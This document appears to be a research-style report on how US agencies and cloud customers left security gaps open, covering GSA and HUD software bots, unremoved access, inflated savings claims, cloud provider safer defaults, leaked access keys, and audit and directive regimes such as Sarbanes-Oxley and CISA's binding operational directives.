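GSA's *IT Security Procedural Guide* (2023) describes two ways for a bot to log in. An attended bot works for a particular employee, its custodian, and signs in as that person. An unattended bot runs on its own and has a separate account, whose password another program changes frequently. Several unattended bots may share one account if they need the same permissions. Either arrangement can make it harder to tell from a system's log who or what made a change.

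Mistakes can do more damage when work is faster. A clerk who enters 40 invoices an hour with the wrong tax code will get 320 wrong in an eight-hour day. A bot that enters 2,000 an hour would get as many wrong in under ten minutes, with no clerk to notice that the totals looked odd.

GSA had good reason to know this, because in 2019 it founded a government-wide group to speed up RPA adoption, the Federal RPA Community of Practice, chaired by GSA's chief financial officer, Gerard Badorrek. The group's *Creating a Robust Controls System for RPA Programs* (2020) warned that a programme's capabilities could "eventually outpace control and compliance mechanisms". The group argued that bots are in one respect less risky than people, because they do only what their developers programmed them to do. That is little help if the instructions are wrong. The group also recommended error logs, automatic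 fail-safes and human approval for certain transactions.

### The monitoring rules GSA deleted

GSA's policy required the programme to set up alerts for any bot that read, wrote or moved more data than it was allowed to. It also required custodians to review their bots' logs every week, and the programme to review each bot's security and activities once a year before approving it for further use.

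The GSA Office of Inspector General found that GSA had done none of this, although it had 119 active bots by December 2022. GSA never developed the alerts or gave custodians access to the logs they were supposed to review. Managers told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic and should not have been in the policy. In February 2023, four months into the audit, GSA issued a new version without them. In its record of the changes, GSA listed clarifying documentation requirements "to align to current practices".

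At 15 minutes each, weekly reviews of 119 bots would take about 1,550 hours a year, less than 1% of the 240,000 hours that GSA said its bots saved annually. The managers had a point, since most of the almost 6,200 reviews a year would probably show a bot doing the same harmless job as the week before. But if the savings figure was right, GSA could easily spare the time. If it was far too high, the reviews might have taken too much time, but then many of the bots might not have been worth running either.

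The annual reviews are harder to call unrealistic, since 119 a year is about one every two working days. GSA could also have kept the strict rules for bots that handled sensitive data and relaxed them for the rest. It already put simple and complex bots through different approval processes.

The auditors objected that GSA had dropped requirements as they pointed out each violation, without first working out which controls it needed. They did not insist on the old rules. GSA replied that its changes kept the bots secure, and that other controls made it technically impossible for a bot to delete thousands of records by mistake before anyone noticed. The auditors pointed out that they had taken their description of this danger from a guide published by GSA's own group. They reported no case of a bot damaging data, so the missing reviews may have done no harm, but an agency that doesn't review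 its bots' activity is less likely to discover small errors.

GSA had also failed to keep its system security plans up to date. Such a plan describes how an agency protects an IT system and what connects to it. The auditors examined the plans for 16 systems that bots used:

- GSA had not updated any of the 16 as its policy required.
- Seven did not mention bots at all.
- Ten did not list and authorise the accounts that bots used.

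The RPA programme therefore had a list of its bots, but someone responsible for one of these systems might not learn from its security plan that a bot had access. In November 2019, GSA added the requirement to update the plans, and four months later it exempted simple bots. The auditors did not separate simple bots from complex ones, so the exemption may explain some of the missing updates.

Divided responsibility probably contributed too. The policy required the RPA programme to make sure the plans were updated, but each system's owners had to update them. The programme's security officials said enforcing this was beyond their responsibilities, resources and authority. When the auditors raised the problem, GSA reduced the requirement to a list of "suggested actions", but it later agreed to restore the requirement.

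### Access left behind by retired bots

By December 2022 GSA had also retired 24 bots, which had 56 custodians. The auditors found that 55 of the 56 kept their access for more than 14 days after the bot's retirement, which the auditors treated as the limit under GSA's access policy. Seven custodians of a bot that handled personal information, including social security numbers, kept their access for almost ten months. Eight custodians still had access to a retired bot at the time of the audit, and GSA removed their access promptly when the auditors told managers. GSA had not removed access for any of the 13 developers who built the retired bots.

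GSA replied that the 14-day rule only required somebody to notify the account managers, and that it switched off retired bots promptly. The policy's wording supports the first point, so the auditors' figure may overstate how often GSA broke the rule, but this doesn't excuse a ten-month delay. Managers had requested removals informally and kept incomplete records, so GSA could not always confirm when or whether a custodian had lost access.

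Switching off a bot also doesn't cancel its custodian's or developer's permission to access the systems it used. The auditors treated this access as unnecessary, although some custodians and developers may have needed it for other work.

The programme's director said that GSA had not considered how to retire bots when it set up the programme. This step is easy to forget because leftover access, like the loose permissions on Twilio's bucket, does not disrupt anyone's work. In June 2023 GSA introduced a removal process for custodians, but it allowed 30 days and did not cover developers.

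The auditors made seven recommendations in August 2024, and four remained open on 31 March 2026, according to GSA's *Administrator's Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2026). GSA had postponed the deadline for those four from July 2025 to August 2026. The GSA OIG entry on the federal oversight website also lists them as open. GSA OIG issued ten reports between late August and 10 November 2026, and none was a follow-up on bot security, according to its *Audit Reports* page.

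Two of the four open recommendations are to assess the monitoring rules and to enforce the policy. The other two are to review the security plans of every system that bots already use. The three closed recommendations concerned the process for approving bots and the removal of access. GSA therefore seems to have made more progress in writing procedures for future cases than in correcting systems already in use.

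### The claim of 240,000 hours

GSA said in its financial report for 2020 that more than 70 bots freed over 240,000 working hours a year. The programme's manager said in GovernmentCIO Media & Research's *GSA's RPA Success Story Provides a Template for Widespread Agency Adoption* that each bot freed about 3,400 hours on average. The goal was 2,000 hours, which GSA regarded as roughly one employee's time.

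In November 2023 GSA's auditors called the 240,000-hour figure inaccurate and unreliable. GSA had not confirmed the hours saved with the people who used the bots. It also had not tracked what each bot cost, so it could not tell whether the programme saved money. The bots may still have saved a great deal of time, but GSA had no sound evidence of how much.

By then similar claims had spread through the government. Route Fifty (2020) reported that when the group launched its handbook for new programmes in January 2020, Badorrek wrote that agencies were eliminating about five hours of work per employee. The group later credited GSA with saving 430,000 hours a year. The housing department's auditors cited that figure as a sign of what other agencies might achieve, but noted that they had not tested it.

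The promised savings also became an argument for less supervision. Federal News Network reported that agencies were getting only a fraction of the possible benefit because they ran bots for eight hours a day while an employee watched them, instead of 24 hours a day.

Inflated estimates probably encouraged agencies to build more bots, but nobody has shown how many more. Agencies had other reasons to expand, including a 2018 recommendation from the White House budget office to use RPA to move staff from routine tasks to more valuable work.

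GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (June 2026) concluded that GSA's finance office had since taken appropriate action on both of the auditors' recommendations, to measure the bots' performance and to track their costs. The review was based on documents, meetings and limited testing, and gave no corrected figure for the hours saved.

### HUD's 14 bots

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) started its programme in 2018, and an early promotional document described its bots as "just the tip of the iceberg". By March 2022 the department reported 14 bots in use, saving 13,644 hours a year. *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023), by the department's Office of Inspector General, found seven distinct bots in use, saving about 1,015 hours.

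The auditors questioned the offices that were supposed to be using the bots. The table groups the offices' answers by the bots' tasks. The third column includes finished bots that HUD had not yet put to use.

| Task | Hours a year HUD reported | Possible hours if HUD used every finished bot | Hours from bots in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports on unspent funds (1 bot) | 9,100 | 952 | 0 |
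| Emailing a survey to grant recipients (1 bot) | 2,100 | 24 | 0 |
| Internal billing (3 bots) | 1,500 | 501 | 501 |
| Other tasks (9 bots) | 944 | 614 | 514 |
| Total | 13,644 | 2,091 | 1,015 |

One bot accounted for two-thirds of HUD's figure. It took about three years to build, and by then staff had already processed the transactions by hand. HUD cut some of the survey bot's planned functions during development but kept the original estimate. An office had estimated 500 hours for the three billing bots together, but HUD counted 500 hours for each.

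The auditors' total is also an estimate, because it relies on what users told them and HUD had no records of the bots' activity to check it against. HUD's system could store logs centrally, but nobody had used that feature, and neither HUD's officials nor the contractor that ran the system knew that the logs were missing. As a result, the IT department didn't know that two offices had abandoned their bots, or that another bot was doing real work in a test environment.

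HUD, like GSA, did not always remove access that was no longer needed. One employee who had been given access to test a bot still had it more than two years later, although HUD had abandoned the project. HUD's list of who could use the system also did not show that five people had permission to make changes. Another bot searched a database under a machine's identity instead of its user's, so the database's owners could not easily tell which employee was responsible for a search.

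The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had spent at least $489,885 on a bot to email employees who were late for their security training, but had never used it. HUD expected the bot to save 100 hours a year, so each hour saved over five years would have cost nearly $1,000. Existing spreadsheet and email programs could probably have done the job. Better controls on spending might have stopped this project early and left more money for supervising useful bots.

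HUD did not dispute the findings. The federal oversight website lists all four of HUD OIG's recommendations as open, including those to keep logs and remove unneeded access.

### An underused bot at the tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) deployed a bot in May 2019 to check whether companies were eligible for government contracts, and expected it to save 11,250 hours a year. TIGTA's *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020), an audit by the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS, estimated that the bot saved 2,740 hours in its first year.

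The auditors blamed underuse of the bot. They estimated the hours saved by matching the bot's records to 1,096 new contracts and multiplying by the 2.5 hours that the IRS thought each check saved. Staff might have done the check by hand for another 1,618 contracts. The IRS had trained all 224 of its contracting staff on the bot but didn't require them to use it, because managers feared that a requirement would hurt morale.

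But underuse can't explain the whole shortfall. To meet its target of saving 11,250 hours at 2.5 hours per check, the IRS needed 4,500 checks a year, but it signed only 2,774 new contracts in the 13 months the auditors examined. Even if everyone had used the bot, the IRS could not have reached its target unless it also expected to save time on checks for other purposes.

The IRS had tested the bot with users before release, and the auditors were satisfied with the tests. But in July 2020, more than a year after deployment, the agency's RPA programme still had no approved charter, management plan or operating model. The operating model was meant to set the agency's standards for building, testing and controlling bots. The IRS had paused work on the programme while it reconsidered its IT spending, and this delayed many of the documents. The agency was already developing five more automation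 projects.

### Central teams

GSA's government-wide group advised agencies to set up a central team to decide who could build bots and put them into use. Otherwise, it warned, "rogue automation builders" might make their own bots on office computers. Spreadsheets pose the same problem, but a bot can also sign in to other systems.

GSA had two such central teams, one for its IT infrastructure office and another, in the finance office, for the rest of the agency. They produced a lot of bots, and GSA could tell its auditors how many were active and how many it had retired, which many organisations can't do for their software subscriptions. But the teams did not carry out the required monitoring or remove a bot's access when they retired it.

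HUD's central office did worse on both counts. Only two people managed its bots, both with other duties and limited training, and its list included bots that nobody used. These cases can't show whether the agencies would have had even less control without a central team. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar organisations with and without such a team, and count unreviewed bots and leftover accounts as well as hours saved.

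GSA's arrangement also gave the people supervising the bots a reason to favour growth. The finance office built most of the agency's bots, and its head led a group with a mandate to speed up adoption. The group's scale for programme maturity started with the number of bots in production. As Repenning and Sterman found in factories, people get more credit for output than for preventing problems.

The group recommended that different people develop, test and operate each bot. An organisation could apply the same principle to the whole programme by giving the job of checking bots to someone whose success doesn't depend on building more. Independence might not be enough, though. GSA's chief information security officer, who was responsible for security across the agency, approved the policy that removed the monitoring rules.

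## Did safer default settings close the gap?

GSA's monitoring rules required extra work every week, and nobody did it. A safer default requires no extra work from the customer. When a cloud provider changes a default, every new system starts with the safer setting, even in a company with no security staff. Amazon and Microsoft made several such changes between 2022 and 2024. Protection spread quickly among new systems, but many older ones kept their old settings.

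### Why defaults work where advice fails

A new default protects every customer who doesn't change it, while advice helps only those who read it, realise that it applies to them and find time to act. If, for example, 60% of customers read a warning, half of those recognise the problem, and half of those fix it, the warning protects 15% of customers.

Customers leave unsafe defaults in place too. *State of Cloud Security* (2024), by the monitoring vendor Datadog, found that a third of virtual machines on Google Cloud, down from 37% a year earlier, had sensitive permissions that came with a default account. The 2026 edition found that 97% of organisations that use Azure's AI services keep the long-lived keys that Azure creates for them.

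People change a default when they have a reason to. Kubernetes is a system that manages large numbers of packaged programs. Amazon's service for running it leaves audit logs off by default, but customers had switched them on in nearly three-quarters of the installations that Datadog examined in 2024.

Providers usually apply a new default only to new systems, because they can't tell which old ones depend on the old setting. If Amazon closed every public storage bucket overnight, some online shops would stop showing their product photos. When AWS, Amazon's cloud business, changed its storage default in 2023, it therefore left existing buckets unchanged, and Microsoft did the same for existing storage accounts.

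The gap then closes only as fast as the old systems' share of the total shrinks. If customers delete a fraction *d* of the old systems each year while the total grows by a fraction *g*, the old systems make up ((1 − *d*) / (1 + *g*))^*t* of the total after *t* years. For example, if customers delete 10% a year and the total grows by 20%, the old systems fall to 42% of the total after three years, but 73% of the original systems still exist with their original settings.

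### Public storage at Microsoft and Amazon

Datadog has published telemetry on its customers' cloud settings every autumn since 2022. *State of AWS Security* (2022) covered just over 600 organisations. Datadog acknowledged that using its own customers biases the results, but argued that they were varied enough to represent Amazon's cloud customers worldwide. Later editions covered thousands of organisations.

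| Datadog's measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure storage containers open to the public | – | 5% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Azure storage containers under a public-access block | – | – | 42% | 58% |
| Amazon buckets open to the public | 2% (wider definition) | 1.5% | 1.48% | – |
| Amazon buckets under a public-access block | – | 73% | 79% | Levelling off |
| Amazon servers that enforce the safer credential service | 7% | 21% | 32% | About half |

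Microsoft's Azure cloud stores files in containers, which belong to storage accounts. Containers were always private by default, but accounts allowed users to make them public. Microsoft's *Choose to allow or disallow blob public access on Azure Storage accounts* (2020) announced an optional switch that blocked public access to a whole account, overriding its containers' settings. More than three years later, Microsoft turned the block on by default for accounts created after November 2023. To make a file in a new account public, somebody now has to change the account's setting and then the container's.

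The share of public containers roughly halved in the first year and halved again in the second. Datadog Security Labs reported the 2025 figures of 1.3% public and 58% under a block.

Growth in the number of containers could explain much of the fall in the public share between 2023 and 2024. Suppose that no container was under a block in 2023, that every container under one in 2024 was new, and that the old ones had not changed. The old containers would make up 58% of the total in 2024, and the public share would have dropped from 5% to 2.9%. The default would still have helped, because without it the new containers might have been public as often as the old ones. The same calculation for 2025 gives 2.1%, well above the reported 1.3%, so owners probably also closed or deleted some old public containers.

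Amazon's figures look less impressive, partly because of their timing. According to AWS's *Heads-Up*, Amazon introduced its public-access block in 2018, and before 2023 it was already the default for buckets that customers created by hand on Amazon's website. The 2023 change extended that default to buckets that scripts and other programs create. Amazon completed the change by 27 April 2023, months before Datadog's 2023 count. The table's only earlier figure, for 2022, uses a wider definition of a public bucket, so it can't serve as a baseline for measuring the change's effect.

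Amazon changed its default earlier than Microsoft, so it serves as a rough comparison. Between 2023 and 2024, the public share halved at Microsoft, which had just changed its default, and stayed flat at Amazon. Publicity about leaks should have influenced customers of both companies, so the difference favours the default as an explanation. However, Microsoft's Azure also started with more than three times Amazon's public share and had further to fall.

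The share of Amazon buckets under a block rose by six percentage points while the public share barely moved, and timing doesn't explain the difference. A bucket under the full block can't be public, so all the public buckets in 2024 were among the 21% without it. About 7% of that group were public, and the rest were already private. Adding the block to a private bucket protects it from a future mistake but doesn't reduce the number of public buckets.

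Owners of public buckets also often want them to be public, so they have a reason to remove the block. Datadog left out buckets set up as websites, but companies also publish images, software and open data from ordinary buckets. The trade publication CIO Dive reported that scans by the security company Tenable between October 2024 and March 2025 found sensitive data in nearly one in ten public buckets. Cable and colleagues had earlier found a similar proportion from file names. If the same proportion held among Datadog's customers, about 1.5 in every 1,000 of their Amazon buckets would be public and contain sensitive data.

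The block offers little help to a company that needs a public bucket. Twilio's customers needed to read its JavaScript file, so Twilio would have had to remove the block, and staff could then still have let strangers change the file. Datadog recommends publishing such files through a content delivery network, a service that keeps copies of files close to users, so that the bucket itself can stay private.

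Datadog's method may also understate the benefit. Its 2024 report counted a bucket as public only if the bucket's policy let anyone read all its files. This count would miss a bucket made public through an access control list, one of the confusing settings that Continella and colleagues described. Amazon's 2023 change also turned those lists off for new buckets, so it may have prevented mistakes that this measure can't detect.

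*Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reports that adoption of Amazon's block was levelling off by 2025, and notes that the default doesn't cover buckets created before April 2023. Adoption is likely to level off once most of the buckets still without the block are either old or public on purpose.

### The safer credential service

The storage defaults would not have prevented the Capital One breach, because the bank's buckets were private and the intruder got in with a server's credentials. Amazon's safer metadata service, released in 2019, makes stealing these credentials much harder, but only if the server also refuses requests in the original form. Azure and Google Cloud enforce similar protection by default, while Amazon left the choice to its customers. In September 2022, 93% of the servers in Datadog's sample still accepted the original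 form, which Datadog blamed on the lack of a safe default.

Amazon then changed its defaults in stages. In late 2022 it added a setting to machine images, the templates for new servers, and turned it on in its popular Amazon Linux 2023 image. Datadog reports that in November 2023 Amazon announced safer defaults for servers started from its website. In March 2024 Amazon let customers require the safer service for all future servers in a region with one setting.

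Organisations enforced the safer service on an average of 25% of their servers in 2023 and 47% in 2024. The share of all servers on which it was enforced rose less, from 21% to 32%. The average counts every organisation equally, however many servers it has, so the difference implies that organisations with many servers tended to enforce the service on a smaller share of them. Enforcement also varied widely in 2024, when 22% of organisations enforced the service on none of their servers and 23% on all of them.

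The effect of the new defaults is clearest in Datadog's comparison of servers by age. In September 2024, customers enforced the safer service on 42% of running servers started in the previous two weeks, but on only 10% of those more than a year old. Some of the difference may come from the organisations themselves. A company that replaces its servers every few days probably has modern tools and skilled staff, whereas one that has left a server untouched for two years may have neglected other things too.

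Even among new servers, 58% accepted the original form. Whether Amazon's changes applied depended on the image the customer used, how the customer started the server, and whether anyone had changed the regional setting. A company that started servers with an old script and an old image could miss all three changes.

Datadog also found that 70% of servers had used only the safer service in the previous two weeks, and concluded that their owners could have enforced it without disrupting anything. Only 32% of servers did enforce it, so another 38% were using only the safer service but leaving the original available to an intruder. Two weeks may be too short to catch a program that runs once a month, but compatibility was probably not the obstacle for most of these servers. Their owners may not have known about the setting, or may have seen no reason to change a server that was working.

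By 2025 about half of Amazon servers enforced the safer service, though older servers were less likely to. That share was much higher than the year before, whereas use of the storage block had not grown much. Companies replace servers fairly often, and the new default can apply each time. They have less reason to replace a storage bucket, which can hold the same files for a decade.

### Old access keys

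Amazon has no comparable default for the long-lived keys that people and programs use to log in to its cloud, so an old key keeps working if the customer does nothing.

Among Amazon users with at least one working key, the share whose oldest key was over three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026, according to Datadog. At Google Cloud, the share rose from about 17% to 29%. Storage and servers at Amazon became better protected over the same period, so a general improvement in customers' habits is unlikely to explain both trends.

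The increase could have happened without any growth in the number of old keys. If a company moves most of its staff to single sign-on and stops creating keys, the old keys it forgot to remove will make up a larger share of those that remain. Some companies probably did this, because the share of organisations that relied entirely on central login for Amazon's website rose from 55% in 2024 to 63% in 2026. But customers were still creating plenty of keys. In 2026, 43% of Amazon users with keys had one created in the past year. Datadog (2025) found that 59% of users had a key more than a year old, almost the same as the year before.

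In Azure, by contrast, the share of applications with a key more than three years old peaked at about 17% in 2024 and fell to about 13% in 2026. Microsoft's web portal limits new application passwords to two years, though administrators can set longer ones with other tools. That limit may have contributed to the fall, because a key with a two-year life expires without anyone having to remember to remove it.

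Warnings have done little to get old Amazon keys removed, even when the keys have leaked. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* describes a test of 10,616 Amazon keys that had appeared in public places, such as shared code, since August 2022. All of them worked when Truffle Security, which sells software for finding leaked keys, first found them, and 88% still worked in August 2026. Half of those whose age it could check were more than five years old.

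Amazon had already detected 12% of the working user keys and restricted what they could do. Of these, 112 had a type of restriction that Amazon stopped applying in 2023, so their owners had had about three years to respond to a warning.

Many of the leaked keys probably matter little. Truffle Security could link only 817 of the 9,308 working keys to a business, and the typical account whose bill it could read had spent three cents in the previous month. Most owners had probably abandoned a small project and forgotten about it. But 768 of the business keys gave full control of a company's account. Amazon's restrictions limit the damage from a leaked key without cutting off every program that uses it, but they leave the owner no urgent reason to replace the key.

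### Compulsory MFA

A default still lets customers choose the less safe setting. Some providers have gone further by making MFA compulsory, including for existing accounts. Datadog (2023) reports that in October 2023, 20.3% of users who had logged in to Amazon's cloud website with their own password did so without MFA. The figure for Microsoft's login service was 20.7%.

Google has published one of the few figures on the results of safer defaults. In February 2022 it reported that account thefts had fallen by half among the 150 million people it had automatically enrolled in two-step verification, under a plan announced in 2021. Google had started with accounts that already had a backup way to confirm identity, such as a phone number. These users may have been more careful than average, so the effect on other people could be larger or smaller. Google also improved its other defences during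 this period, and without a comparison group it isn't clear how much of the fall came from enrolment.

In October 2019 Microsoft turned on a set of security defaults, including MFA, for organisations new to its login service. In May 2022 it reported that organisations with these defaults had 80% fewer compromised accounts than its customers as a whole, and it began extending the defaults to existing customers that had never changed their settings. The defaults may not explain all of the difference, because the figure compares different groups of customers rather than the same customers before and after the change. New customers tend to be small, and may have fewer forgotten accounts and attract fewer attackers. In October 2024 Microsoft also began requiring MFA from everyone who signs in to manage Azure, however old the account.

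GitHub told code contributors that they would lose access to parts of the site unless they enabled two-factor authentication. It reported in 2024 that 95% of those who received the requirement in 2023 had complied. This is strong evidence that people change their settings when they face a deadline with a consequence, but it doesn't show how many account thefts the change prevented.

Snowflake made MFA the default for people who log in to customer accounts created from October 2024, and planned to extend the requirement to existing accounts later. The companies that lost data in the 2024 thefts already had accounts, so a rule for new accounts alone would have left their passwords and settings unchanged.

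The Drift thefts showed that MFA doesn't protect the keys and tokens that programs use. When providers make passwords harder to exploit, long-lived keys become more attractive to thieves.

### Limits of the before-and-after comparisons

All these measurements show that settings changed around the time providers changed their defaults, but other things changed too. Amazon and Microsoft publicised the risks, security companies sold tools to detect them, and customers read about breaches. Datadog attributes the spread of Amazon's storage block to wider awareness as well as to the new default.

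Datadog's customers also change from year to year. If it gains many young companies whose systems are all new, its averages will improve even if nobody corrects an old setting. Datadog changed its definition of a public bucket after 2022, so the reported fall from 2% to 1.5% may not be real.

A private bucket is safer than a public one. But the storage and server figures don't count thefts, so we can't tell from these reports how many thefts the new defaults prevented, or how many thieves switched to stealing keys. Datadog reported that most of the incidents it investigated in 2024 began with a stolen identity, such as a person's password or a program's key.

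A better test would compare buckets created in the weeks just before the default changed in April 2023 with those created just after, since the two groups should be alike in most other respects. If far fewer of the later buckets became public by mistake, the new default would be the most likely reason. Amazon has the records to make this comparison, and companies such as Datadog could make a smaller version. To measure the effect on thefts, a provider could also introduce a default in randomly chosen accounts and compare them with the rest before extending it to everyone.

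### Broken scripts and renamed servers

Safer defaults create work for customers whose systems relied on the old settings. Before the storage change, AWS (2022) told customers that they would have to deliberately enable public access for the few applications that needed public buckets, and that they might need to update some set-up scripts.

The change could break scripts for Terraform, a tool that creates cloud systems from written instructions. On the project's page, ewbankkit's *Notice* warned that some instructions that had always worked would produce errors for new buckets. If a script created a bucket and then used an access control list to make it public, Amazon would reject the second step. In one common setup, Amazon would also reject an instruction to make the bucket private, because the new default turned off access control lists. The customer could often fix this by deleting the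 instruction, since the bucket was already private, but first had to find out why the script had failed.

These failures are safer than the mistakes they replace, because staff notice an error sooner than a storage bucket left open. But an error also pressures them to remove the block quickly, and they may not restore it, as happened with Twilio's permissions.

An employee can remove the block on public access from an existing storage bucket by clicking a few times and typing "confirm", according to AWS's *Configuring block public access settings for your S3 buckets*. If the company also applies the block to its whole account or organisation, the employee can't undo it for a single bucket, because Amazon always enforces the strictest setting.

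Changing the credential service can cause less obvious trouble. Datadog Security Labs noted that some applications and scripts could not use the safer version without changes. *Migrating Datadog Agent to IMDSv2* (Shiina, 2026) tested Datadog's own monitoring program and found that servers could appear under different names if their owners enforced the safer version without adjusting the program. An alert that looks for a server by its old name might then stop working, so a company could weaken its monitoring while making its credentials safer.

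Providers could reduce these problems by checking which systems still use the old method. Datadog used Amazon's logs to identify the 70% of servers that had used only the safer credential service. After a longer period of checking, Amazon could offer to enforce the safer service on those servers first. It could also give the owners of the other 30% a list of the programs they need to update.

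## Did laws, deadlines, audits and insurance close the gap?

Many owners of old servers and access keys left them alone because they had no urgent reason to act. Regulators, auditors and insurers can give them one. Governments have ordered organisations to fix specific flaws by set dates, let outsiders check their controls, and tell people when their data is stolen. Insurers have refused to cover companies without basic security. Some of this pressure changed how organisations ran their systems, but some mainly produced documents.

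### Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Radical Compliance's *A Question on SOX Compliance Costs* explains that section 404(a) requires every public company to assess its own controls over financial reporting, and section 404(b) requires larger companies to have an independent auditor check those controls. A company must disclose any *material weakness*, a fault serious enough to let a significant error into its accounts. Investors can therefore learn about a missing control before it causes a loss.

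The requirement covers computer systems because they produce most financial accounts. An auditor will usually ask who can change the accounting software, who can approve a payment, and whether former employees can still log in.

Some companies repaired the control weaknesses they disclosed. Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues (2008) studied companies that had reported such weaknesses and measured how closely the estimates in their accounts matched the cash later received or paid. The match improved at companies whose auditors confirmed a repair, compared with companies that had not fixed the problem. A company that repairs its controls may hire better accountants at the same time, so the controls may not explain all of the improvement.

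Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, compared companies just above and just below a size limit in the rules. Companies could delay compliance if their publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million. Companies close to the limit should otherwise be similar, so differences that appear after the rule takes effect probably come from the rule. Iliev found that section 404 made companies report their earnings more conservatively, as Congress had intended, but compliance was expensive, and on balance the rule reduced the market value of small firms. An early draft of the paper, quoted by Sequence Inc. (2007), found that section 404 roughly doubled audit fees.

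A company's share price reflects what the law costs and saves that company, but not any benefit to people who trade with it or invest elsewhere, so the fall in share values doesn't show whether the law was worth having. The result also applies to companies near the limit, and small companies paid far more relative to their size. In early GAO figures reported in Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*, the smallest public companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents at the largest.

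GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined 100 cases from 2022 and 2023 in which a company had to correct its published accounts. Among companies exempt from an outside audit of their controls, 73% cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59% of companies required to have one. Many audited companies in the sample therefore still had weak controls. GAO warned that the sample does not represent companies in general. It also includes only companies that had made an error, so it can't be used to estimate how many errors the audits prevented.

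Some companies tried to avoid the rule. *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* found that firms near the threshold temporarily lowered their market value in the quarters that counted towards it, partly by making their earnings look worse. Cunningham (2025) told a committee of Congress that Sarbanes-Oxley had become a costly system that too often puts process ahead of performance.

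### The order to fix listed flaws

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can give federal civilian agencies compulsory orders called binding operational directives. Its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, issued the early ones. After a 2015 order on critical software flaws, agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 within 30 days, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Finds DHS Directives Effective in Helping Federal Agencies Address Cyber Risks*. GAO's *Information Technology* (2020) found the orders often effective, but agencies sometimes finished late and the department did not consistently check compliance.

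In November 2021 CISA issued CISA's *BOD 22-01*, which works like this:

1. CISA keeps a public catalogue of flaws. To enter it, a flaw needs a standard identification number, reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and a known remedy.
2. Each entry has a deadline. The default was two weeks for recent flaws and six months for those numbered before 2021, though CISA soon moved to three weeks for most new entries.
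3. Agencies must fix the flaw everywhere by that date or take the affected system off the network. CISA grants no waivers.
4. Agencies report their progress to CISA, if possible automatically through a shared dashboard.

The catalogue covers only a small share of known flaws. When it passed 1,000 entries in 2023, about a quarter of a million flaws were known, and attackers have used fewer than 4% of all known flaws, according to Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*.

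The best comparison comes from Bitsight, a company that sells security ratings and scans the whole internet. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used those scans to check whether more than a million organisations fixed listed flaws on time. The scans could detect about a fifth of the catalogue, and only on internet-facing systems. When critical flaws had a one-week deadline, federal agencies met it in 53.6% of cases and other organisations in 34.2%. Across all deadlines, the share of flaws fixed on time was about 15 percentage points higher for federal agencies, a relative difference of 63%.

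Anyone can read the catalogue, so the agencies had no more information than other organisations, but they were under orders to act on it. Comparing the two groups is therefore more useful than the more striking comparison between listed and unlisted flaws, in which organisations took about 175 days to fix half of the listed flaws and 621 days to fix half of the unlisted ones. Listed flaws tend to be more severe, and organisations fix severe flaws faster anyway. Among flaws of medium severity, listing made almost no difference to the speed of repair.

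The order may not explain the whole 15 points. Federal agencies are large, and Edwards found that larger organisations fix flaws faster. The analysis also doesn't show how fast agencies were before 2021. But government bodies as a group, including state and local ones, were slow, so being public doesn't by itself explain the agencies' speed.

CISA's own figures also suggest that the federal order sped up patching. Goldstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that the share of listed flaws left open for 45 days or more had fallen by 72% at federal agencies, and by 31% at state and local governments and infrastructure operators that had signed up for CISA's free scans. The second group was under no order to patch. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the scans and the general trend would account for 31 points of the federal fall, and the order for the other 41. But the second group had volunteered,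 CISA did not give the starting levels, and it was assessing its own programme. The Record reported that Eric Goldstein, then a senior CISA official, also told Congress that federal exposure through internet-facing listed flaws fell by 79% between the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, even though the catalogue grew.

Agencies achieved this although, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, the 2021 order did not penalise missed deadlines. The pressure to comply probably came from the dashboard and CISA's duty to send an annual status report to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the White House budget office and the National Cyber Director.

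Repairs for nearly half of the most urgent flaws still missed their deadlines, and even a repair made on time could come too late. CISA estimated that, of the flaws attackers exploit, half are exploited within two days of disclosure and three-quarters within 28 days. In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a new order that ranks flaws by how exposed the system is, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate its use, and how much damage it allows. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* reports that the tightest deadline is now three days, while agencies can postpone work on low-risk flaws. In some cases, agencies must also check whether an intruder got in before the repair.

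Organisations outside government have made less use of the same list. They fully fixed 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon's annual data breach report, as cited by Tenable, which sells scanning tools.

### The order on cloud settings

CISA applied the same approach to cloud services in December 2024. Its recommended settings had been optional for agencies until the new order, according to Federal News Network's *CISA directs agencies to find, fix cloud security misconfigurations* (2024). The order, CISA's *BOD 25-01*, set three deadlines in 2025. Agencies had to list their *tenants*, the separate areas that a cloud provider sets aside for each customer, by 21 February. They had to run CISA's checking tool and start reporting the results by 25 April, and apply every mandatory setting by 20 June. The first version covered only Microsoft's office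 programs.

Agencies must apply the settings to new tenants and start monitoring them before authorising them for use. This requirement is meant to prevent the gap, whereas most of the other measures in this section deal with systems already running.

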